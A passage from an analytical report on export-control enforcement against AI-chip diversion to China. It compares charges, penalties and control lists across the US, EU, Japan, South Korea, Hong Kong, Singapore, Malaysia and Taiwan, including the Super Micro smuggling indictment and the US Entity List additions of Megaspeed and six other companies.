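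BIS also says that a 2023 control already covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, including those in a data centre where such a company used more than half the computing power. Holland & Knight reports that the bureau advises anyone who violated this control to disclose it voluntarily. A Malaysian prosecutor could not use that interpretation, because renting computing power openly to a Chinese customer does not require lying and the servers never cross a border.

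### Seven companies on the Entity List

On 23 November, BIS filed a second measure, which added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* names the others as Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata in Singapore; MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix in Malaysia; and Megaspeed's Thai company. All seven now need a licence for anything subject to US export regulations, which BIS will generally refuse.

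BIS justified the listings by citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the notice does not say any diversion took place. A committee of officials can act on a risk, but a criminal court needs proof of a past offence. This is largely why the United States could blacklist Megaspeed while Singapore still had not charged it after 21 months of investigation.

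Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that owns Apex, called Apex's addition to the US export blacklist "erroneous" and said it would pursue every legal avenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Apex reportedly buys computing capacity in South-East Asia for Alibaba, which it can do without moving any chips to China.

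The effect of the listing is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the notice omits the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. A prosecutor in Singapore who charges someone with lying to Dell does not need to settle this dispute.

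### Nvidia's reported pause and Malaysia's response

After the licensing rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. The rule does not ban such shipments, so a pause would go further than the law requires. Nvidia also had its own reasons for caution, as its board had just announced a committee to oversee export-control compliance, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

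Malaysia has a great deal to lose from an interruption in chip supply. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, nearly 44% of the national total, and people in the industry estimate that about half the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. Even before the rule appeared, bankers told The Straits Times that about half the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. One banker said that no lender would finance a company once the United States opened an investigation into it.

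Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country did not enforce foreign unilateral controls. Within about three weeks, its deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, promised that Malaysia would support and comply with American rules for data centres that use American chip technology. The government has directed operators using chips made with processes of five nanometres or below to follow the BIS rule.

The ministry had already responded to the blacklist on 24 November, saying that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). If an operator in Johor evicts Apex after getting this advice, Apex will have lost its premises because of an American list, even though nobody has charged it with an offence in Malaysia and no Malaysian court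 has heard from it.

These measures come much closer to enforcing American controls than the criminal cases do. Ignoring the advice would not in itself be a crime, but an agency that approves investments has other ways to put pressure on an operator.

### Is a domestic charge American enforcement under another name?

Critics of the prosecutions can point to their timing. Singapore's police raided 22 locations in February 2025, about a month after China's DeepSeek released a powerful AI model and American officials began asking whether it had obtained chips through Singapore. Malaysia issued its chip directive in July 2025, when newspapers were reporting American plans to restrict its supply of chips and it was negotiating tariffs with the United States.

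Critics can also ask whether the police would have investigated without the American controls. Companies fairly often misdescribe themselves to suppliers, and a buyer who falsely claimed to be the end user of office printers would probably hear from the supplier's lawyers rather than the police. On this view, American policy determines who is charged with fraud.

Governments reply that they are protecting their own interests. Singapore's economy depends partly on trade, so it needs foreign suppliers and customs officers to trust documents from there. The mattress prosecutions are some evidence that its concern goes beyond chips. They are weak evidence of independence from Washington, however, because those exporters were also allegedly evading an American measure.

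Nvidia's reported pause is better evidence for the governments' reply. If suppliers cannot tell honest buyers in Johor from dishonest ones, they may stop selling to both. Malaysia therefore has an interest in punishing lies about servers, although American policy made those lies so harmful to everyone else.

The most persuasive evidence that states act independently of Washington is that they have made decisions the United States probably did not want. Singapore let Alice Huang leave in February 2026 because its police lacked evidence, although the United States was still investigating Megaspeed. In 2012, Singapore's High Court refused to extradite two people over components for Iran because it would not enforce American trade policy.

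A defendant who could prove political pressure would still have trouble using it in court. In *Ramalingam Ravinthran v Attorney-General* (2012), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that judges should presume that prosecutors use their discretion lawfully unless the defendant shows otherwise, for example by proving that they treated him worse than an equally guilty person without a valid reason. Wei's lawyers would need to find a comparable buyer who lied to a supplier and went free. Evidence that an American official had welcomed the charges would not be enough.

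Motive matters even less in Taiwan, because prosecutors there must generally bring charges if they have enough evidence, except for some minor offences. A court in Keelung has to decide whether Yu forged the attachments to his permit application, and the trade agreement doesn't affect the answer, even if it made prosecutors keener to investigate.

The critics are therefore right that American policy probably influences which cases the police pursue, but they have not shown that the resulting charges enforce American law. A government anxious about licences could still stretch its own offences. The risk seems greatest in Malaysia, where section 12 does not cover commercial uses, so prosecutors might argue that every large AI server has a potential weapons use. If a court accepted that argument to keep the country in good standing with Washington, the case would be independent in name only.

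### China's laws against foreign sanctions

China pushes transit states in the opposite direction. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 concerns "discriminatory restrictive measures". These are broadly measures that a foreign state takes against Chinese people or organisations, in breach of international law, to hold China back. The Chinese government decides which measures qualify. In May 2025 it warned that anyone who helped carry out American restrictions on Huawei's Ascend AI chips might be breaking the law.

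Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law bars anyone from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese person or organisation harmed by a breach can sue in a Chinese court. In one case at the Nanjing Maritime Court, a Chinese offshore engineering company sued a foreign customer that had withheld payment because of American sanctions, and the customer settled.

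The government can also put people and organisations on its own list if they directly or indirectly help to make, decide on or implement such a measure. It can refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. It can also list their close relatives, and its decision is final.

China has used these powers against companies that helped a foreign investigation. In October 2025 its commerce ministry sanctioned five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, for assisting a US trade inquiry into Chinese shipping and shipbuilding. The following month, after a truce with Washington, it suspended the sanctions for a year.

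China's commerce ministry issued rules in January 2021 that apply when a foreign law with extraterritorial effect wrongly stops a Chinese company from doing normal business with a third country. For example, a US re-export licence requirement might stop a Chinese company from buying a server from a Malaysian dealer. The ministry can order people not to comply with the foreign law, and a Chinese company that loses money because someone complied anyway can sue for compensation.

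At the Taiwanese hearing, the economist Wang Guo-chen advised companies to watch out for China's security reviews and blocking orders. He was otherwise unworried about economic retaliation. He said China's restrictions on rare earth exports had done limited damage because Chinese provinces depend on rare earth sales.

### Does a fraud or customs charge lower the exposure?

A fraud charge probably lowers the risk for a supplier that does business in China. If Dell refuses to deliver servers to a Chinese customer and cites American export controls, the customer can claim that Dell is implementing a discriminatory measure. If Dell instead cancels the order because the buyer lied about his identity, it has an ordinary commercial reason that would make sense under almost any legal system.

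The protection is incomplete, because the supplier's employee may have to testify that the company asked about the end user to comply with American controls. A prosecutor could limit the problem by asking mainly what the buyer said and whether it was true, and by formally ordering the company to produce its records. The company could then say that it was obeying a Singapore order in a Singapore fraud case.

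A customs charge is even safer for the supplier, which may not need to testify because the defendant lied to the state. Customs officers can explain, without mentioning American policy, why their own form requires a destination.

The operator in Johor who evicts Apex has much less protection. He would be acting on a Malaysian agency's advice, but that advice is openly based on an American list. If he had business in China, Alibaba might sue him there. He could argue that the law protects Chinese companies and Apex is Singaporean, but the Chinese court would have to ignore who owns Apex. He would have a stronger defense if he could show that Apex had broken its lease.

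The choice of charge protects officials less, because a Chinese decision to sanction them is political and they cannot appeal against it. Article 15 also allows countermeasures against foreigners who harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, even if they have not implemented any sanctions. A Taiwanese prosecutor would be exposed whatever the charge, because Beijing claims jurisdiction over Taiwan. But a minister in Kuala Lumpur who says that a trader lied to Malaysian customs gives Beijing less to object to than one who promises to comply with American rules.

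Chinese law forbids people and organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval, whatever the charge. If the only record of a false end-user statement is on a server in a supplier's Shanghai office, the supplier needs approval to hand it over in a fraud case as well as in an export control case.

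## How other jurisdictions handle diverted chips

A trader who sends a server with eight H100s to China without a licence could face up to 20 years in prison in the United States and seven in Japan, but only a fine or trading penalties in Taiwan. Much of the difference comes from the control lists, but these lists are a poor guide to which jurisdictions bring cases. Japan has made the export a crime but has no publicly known chip prosecution, while Singapore has charged five people and six companies even though its list has no entry for AI chips.

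### The Super Micro case in New York

The United States wrote the rules that most diverted chips break, so its prosecutors can charge the diversion directly. Their largest case, unsealed in March 2026, is against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. (Chang is not the Nvidia manager of the same surname in the Keelung case.)

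The three allegedly had a South-East Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order about $2.5 billion of servers for customers in China. Many went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes. The Department of Justice says that about $510 million worth reached China this way over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

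Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds that staff had placed on shipments. Chang also allegedly found a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had room for its purchases. The group allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers for an audit in August 2025. Sun and a broker then prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December, using a hair dryer to move the serial number stickers.

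The March indictment has three counts, all for conspiracy.

| Count | What the defendants allegedly agreed to do | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Send controlled servers to China without a licence | 20 years |
| Smuggling | Get goods out of the United States illegally | Five years |
| Defrauding the United States | Obstruct the government's work by deceit | Five years |

Conspiracy suits a diversion case because the crime is the agreement, so prosecutors do not have to trace each server to a building in China. On the export count, they must show that the defendants acted wilfully, meaning they knew their conduct was unlawful. That should be fairly easy if a jury believes the evidence about the dummy servers, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason for them.

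The third count does not require a loss of property, a requirement that has caused problems in American fraud cases about exports. In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy to defraud the United States includes obstructing its lawful functions by deceit, even if the government loses no money. That definition covers misleading a Commerce Department inspector.

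Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne). He has a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. The lawyer said the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

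Chang has not appeared in court. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its law generally bars it from extraditing its own citizens. Sun is also Taiwanese, but he was in California when he was charged. The indictment describes executives of Company-1 and several brokers as taking part, but it names only three defendants. If the others stay in South-East Asia or China, American prosecutors may never be able to try them, and the real servers are also out of the prosecutors' reach.

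A US federal court can order the supplier, Super Micro, to produce its emails, which Singapore's police spent more than a year trying to get in the Megaspeed inquiry. American prosecutors therefore have good access to the records of the sale but poor access to the buyers, whereas a transit state can usually reach the buyers but has trouble getting the records.

Other American cases also have a strong local connection. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with trying to buy chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. In October, officers arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

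### The European Union: one list, 27 prosecutors

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation applies directly in every member state. Anyone who exports a listed item from the EU needs an authorisation, whatever the destination.

Until recently the EU's export control list mostly repeated what Wassenaar and similar groups had agreed. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (European Commission, 2025). The new list took effect that November. It also covers risks on which the international groups could not agree unanimously (University of Liège, 2025), so the EU can add items that a single Wassenaar member, such as Russia, has blocked.

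The additions, known as the "500" series, include advanced computing circuits under entry 3A501. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* gives the example of field-programmable logic devices, chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them. GPUs are a different product. According to AEB's *Check your material master*, the EU then expanded the entry's list of circuits from 20 November 2026. It is uncertain whether either version of the entry covers an H100 or a B300.

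The older entry for computers probably does cover an eight-GPU H100 server, but not one with B300s, because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic.

If 3A501 covers GPUs, an exporter could not easily avoid the controls by shipping them inside a server. A general note to the EU list extends the controls to unlisted goods if a listed component is their "principal element" and could feasibly be removed. Officials weigh the component's quantity, value and know-how. GPUs account for most of the value of an AI server, so officials would have a strong argument that they are its principal element. The bill before Taiwan's legislature refers only to integrated circuits and would benefit from a similar note.

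The regulation is narrower for goods that only pass through the EU. Member states can stop listed goods in transit if the goods may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A shipment to an ordinary Chinese data centre would not normally meet that condition.

No EU-wide prosecutor handles these offences. The regulation requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, which vary by country. An unlicensed export generally carries up to five years in prison in Germany, and up to six in the Netherlands if it was deliberate. Most listed goods can also move between member states without a licence, so a German company might buy a server and a Polish one store it before it leaves the EU from Rotterdam. Investigators in three countries would then each have part of the evidence. As of early December 2026, no European prosecution over diverted AI chips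 was publicly known.

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It does not cover the chip controls, so a Dutch distributor can refuse a suspicious order because of American rules without violating the statute.

### Japan lists the chips

Japan has controlled advanced chips by their AI performance since 28 May 2025. Among other conditions, the listed circuits must have total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000 and be able to exchange data with chips other than ordinary memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Computers containing such circuits are listed separately, according to *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing* (Hamamoto, 2026), an analysis by an export control software company. Exporters need a licence for every destination.

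The United States used almost the same two tests in October 2022, with a TPP threshold of 4,800. It dropped the data-transfer test a year later, after Nvidia had designed the H800 for China with the H100's processing power but slower links between chips. The table applies the two Japanese conditions to four chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Data transfer, gigabytes per second | TPP | Meets both conditions? |
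|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 1,030 | 15,800 | Yes |
| B300 | At least 1,800 | About 54,000 | Yes |
| H800 | About 530 | 15,800 | No |
| H20 | About 1,030 | 2,400 | No |

Japan's May 2025 text therefore seems to have left open the gap that the United States closed in 2023. The gap matters less now, because few smugglers would choose an H800 over a newer chip, and Japan had revised its specifications for integrated circuits by February 2026.

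In Japan, anyone who exports without a required licence faces up to seven years in prison, a fine of up to 20 million yen (roughly $130,000), or both. The maximum fine rises to five times the value of the goods if that is more. For items connected with nuclear and similar weapons, the maximum prison term is ten years.

Japan's catch-all control is also wider than Malaysia's, because it covers conventional weapons. Exporters of certain unlisted goods, including integrated circuits, must apply for a licence if they confirm that the goods will be used for such weapons or if the buyer's background gives cause for concern, according to the trade ministry's presentation *Update on Japan’s Export Controls* (2025). An H800 bound for a Chinese missile factory would therefore need a licence even if it was not on the list. Most of the reform took effect on 9 October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's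 *Updates regarding export controls and sanctions against the Russian Federation, etc*.

The Keelung case looks like a good test of this law. In April 2026, eight B300 servers went from Taiwan to Japan, then to Hong Kong and mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that they passed through a Japanese company that the defendants controlled. If that company imported the servers and sent them on without a licence, somebody probably committed a crime under Japanese law, even if every document was accurate. This would be less clear if the servers were only transferred between planes in Japan, because Japan generally exempts goods that land temporarily on their way elsewhere unless there is a weapons concern.

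In May, Japan's customs bureau and trade ministry did not respond to questions about the route, The Straits Times reported in *Taiwan said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to China via Japan*. By early December, no charges in Japan over the servers were publicly known.

A failed prosecution has given Japanese investigators reason to be cautious about export control cases. In 2020, Tokyo police arrested three executives of Ohkawara Kakohki, a machinery maker, for exporting spray dryers to China that allegedly fell under controls on biological weapons equipment. The classification was doubtful, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2021. By then, one of the three had died of cancer after judges repeatedly refused him bail. The Tokyo High Court ruled in 2025 that the arrests and indictments had been unlawful. An AI chip is easier to classify than a spray dryer because its data sheet lists its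 performance, but prosecutors who remember the case will probably want to know exactly which model was exported.

### South Korea ties fines to the goods' value

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export listed strategic goods. An unlicensed export carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the value of the goods. The maximums rise to seven years and five times the value if the exporter meant to help proliferate the goods internationally. The Act also has a permit system for transit and transshipment.

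Law professor Ching-Fu Lin recommended similar fines at Taiwan's November hearing. South Korea could fine someone $30 million for illegally exporting listed servers worth $10 million. Taiwan's current maximum is about $92,500.

The weakness is South Korea's list, which largely follows Wassenaar and the other international groups and so probably misses B300 servers too. South Korea can add to it when it wants to. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, South Korea matched many of its allies' export restrictions through its own rules.

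### Hong Kong has the powers but rejects unilateral sanctions

Hong Kong is a known stop for hardware on its way to mainland China. Its own Import and Export Ordinance, with the regulations under it, requires a licence to import or export listed strategic goods. The requirement covers exports to the mainland because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory. Trading without a licence is punishable by up to seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. Goods that pass through Hong Kong on the same ship or aircraft need a licence only if they are on a shorter list of sensitive items.

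The import licence should give investigators a record of every lawful import of listed goods, which customs can compare with exports. Malaysia lacks such a record. But Hong Kong's list also follows the international groups, so the eight B300 servers from Japan may not have needed a licence there.

Hong Kong says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those that individual countries impose. Its chief executive, John Lee, took this position in October 2022, when a superyacht linked to a Russian under Western sanctions anchored in the harbour. He said the authorities could not act without a legal basis.

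That policy does not prevent a fraud case like Singapore's. Under Hong Kong's Theft Ordinance, fraud requires deceiving someone into an act that benefits another person or harms someone. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. A buyer who got servers by lying to a supplier would have received a benefit even if he paid in full. Hong Kong would be enforcing its own law, just as Singapore is, but no such case over AI chips was publicly known by early December. Hong Kong's government has less reason than Singapore's to look for one, because punishing people for getting chips to mainland companies would be awkward for a city under Chinese sovereignty.

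### The answers in one table

The table gives each jurisdiction's position in early December 2026. "None known" refers to public cases, since police often keep investigations quiet.

| | AI chips on the local list? | Transit and re-export covered? | Unlicensed shipment to China a crime? | Longest prison term | Unprompted chip case? | Position on other states' controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
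| United States | Yes | Yes, including re-exports by foreigners abroad | Yes | 20 years | Yes, under the rules it wrote | Wants others to match its own |
| European Union | Some advanced circuits; GPUs uncertain | Re-export yes; transit mainly for weapons or military uses | Yes, if listed | Varies; five years in Germany | None known | Blocks some US sanctions, not chip controls |
| Japan | Yes | Re-export yes; temporary landings mostly exempt | Yes | Seven years; ten for some weapons-related goods | None known | Partly matches US rules in its own law |
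| South Korea | Some servers, as computers | Yes, with conditions | Yes, if listed | Five years; seven with intent to proliferate | None known | Has matched allies' controls on Russia |
| Hong Kong | Some servers, as computers | Re-export yes; transit for sensitive goods | Yes, if listed | Seven years | None known | Enforces UN sanctions only |
| Singapore | Some servers, as computers | Yes, with exemptions for short stays | Yes, if listed | Two years for a first export offence; 20 for fraud | Yes, fraud charges since 2025 | Does not enforce them, but tells companies not to evade them |
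| Malaysia | No, but a directive sets thresholds | Yes | Only with a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction | Ten years | Investigations, no charges | Does not enforce unilateral controls |
| Taiwan | Some servers, as computers; wider listing planned | Partly | Not for AI servers | Five years, for forgery or breach of trust | Yes, charges in August 2026 | Has promised to match US rules |

### How the list changes the outcome

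Suppose a trader openly sends a single B300 server he owns to a commercial data centre in Shenzhen, without lying to anyone. If he ships it from the United States without a licence he knows he needs, he commits a crime. The same is probably true in Japan. In South Korea, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan, the control-list entry for computers does not cover the server, so he has probably committed no export offence unless another entry covers it. In Malaysia, the server is well above the control thresholds, but the Strategic Trade Act requires a reason to suspect a weapons use, and he has none.

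Cases involving older servers can be easier to prosecute. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (Feroz, 2025) reports that Singapore's current control list took effect on 1 December 2025 and follows the EU's 2024 list. The Singapore list therefore predates the EU's "500" series, but it should still cover an H100 server as a powerful computer. News reports that Singapore has no semiconductor export controls of its own are slightly overstated.

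Singapore's prosecutors have not explained why they charged fraud and not illegal export. One likely reason is that an export charge would have required proof of which chips the servers contained. Another is the penalty, since a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act carries at most two years in prison, compared with 20 for fraud.

### Ports that depend on passing cargo

Jurisdictions that depend on transit trade have a reason to leave most passing cargo alone. Singapore requires permits for the transshipment and transit of goods on two special schedules. Other listed goods need a permit only if they stay in a free trade zone for more than 21 days for air cargo or 45 days for sea cargo, or if someone knows or suspects that they will be used in weapons of mass destruction. A listed server outside those schedules could therefore arrive by air, stay in an airport warehouse for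 two weeks and leave without a strategic goods permit.

The exemption is sensible for a port that handles huge numbers of mostly harmless containers, but it also leaves a smuggler who moves quickly with fewer forms to falsify. For such shipments, the false statement to the supplier may be the only offence left.

Dependence on trade can also give a jurisdiction a reason to act against diversion once foreign suppliers become suspicious. Singapore tells businesses not to use their association with the country to get around any trading partner's export controls. Hong Kong also depends on trade, but much of that trade is with mainland China, so American suppliers have less influence there.

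### Alliances produce rules faster than trials

Close American partners have been quicker to add advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to their export control lists. EU members notified the Commission of their new commitments on 23 May 2025, five days before Japan's controls took effect. The two sets of controls cover similar technology, including cryogenic cooling equipment and advanced lithography tools. The timing suggests coordination, but Hamamoto attributes most of Japan's changes to agreements in Wassenaar and similar groups, and only some to American policy.

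These commitments have not yet led to known prosecutions for chip diversion in Europe or Japan. One reason may be that there was less diversion to find, since most known routes ran through South-East Asia. Companies in Japan and much of Europe could also face local licensing questions earlier in a sale, which may deter some smugglers. But the eight servers in the Keelung case suggest that a good control list does not stop a shipment if nobody at the border recognises the goods.

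### What prosecutors may decline to charge

German prosecutors, like those in Taiwan, must generally bring a case if they have enough evidence. Japanese and South Korean prosecutors may suspend a prosecution even when the evidence would support a conviction, taking into account the offender's circumstances and the seriousness of the crime. Singapore, Hong Kong and the United States also leave the decision to prosecutors, and deals like Sun's are routine in the United States.

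Discretion is useful in export control because many breaches are mistakes. According to Japanese government data for 2024, cited by Hamamoto, 52% of violations were due to classification errors. In one example from METI's presentation, a company relied on a manufacturer's incorrect certification that its goods were not controlled. The ministry thinks the exporter should have checked for itself, but a warning seems a better response to such a mistake than a trial.

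A diversion case is different if the exporter used a shell company or fake papers. Even then, prosecutors with discretion can decline to prosecute because they think a foreign trial is enough or the diplomatic harm would be too great, and they usually don't have to give reasons. Taiwan's prosecutors had less freedom to decline once they had evidence of forged documents in Keelung. Taiwan has a criminal case over the B300 servers, while Japan, through which eight of them passed, apparently does not. The Taiwanese prosecutors' duty to prosecute may explain the difference, but the simpler explanation is that Taiwan's customs officers found 56 of the servers on a dock in Taiwan.
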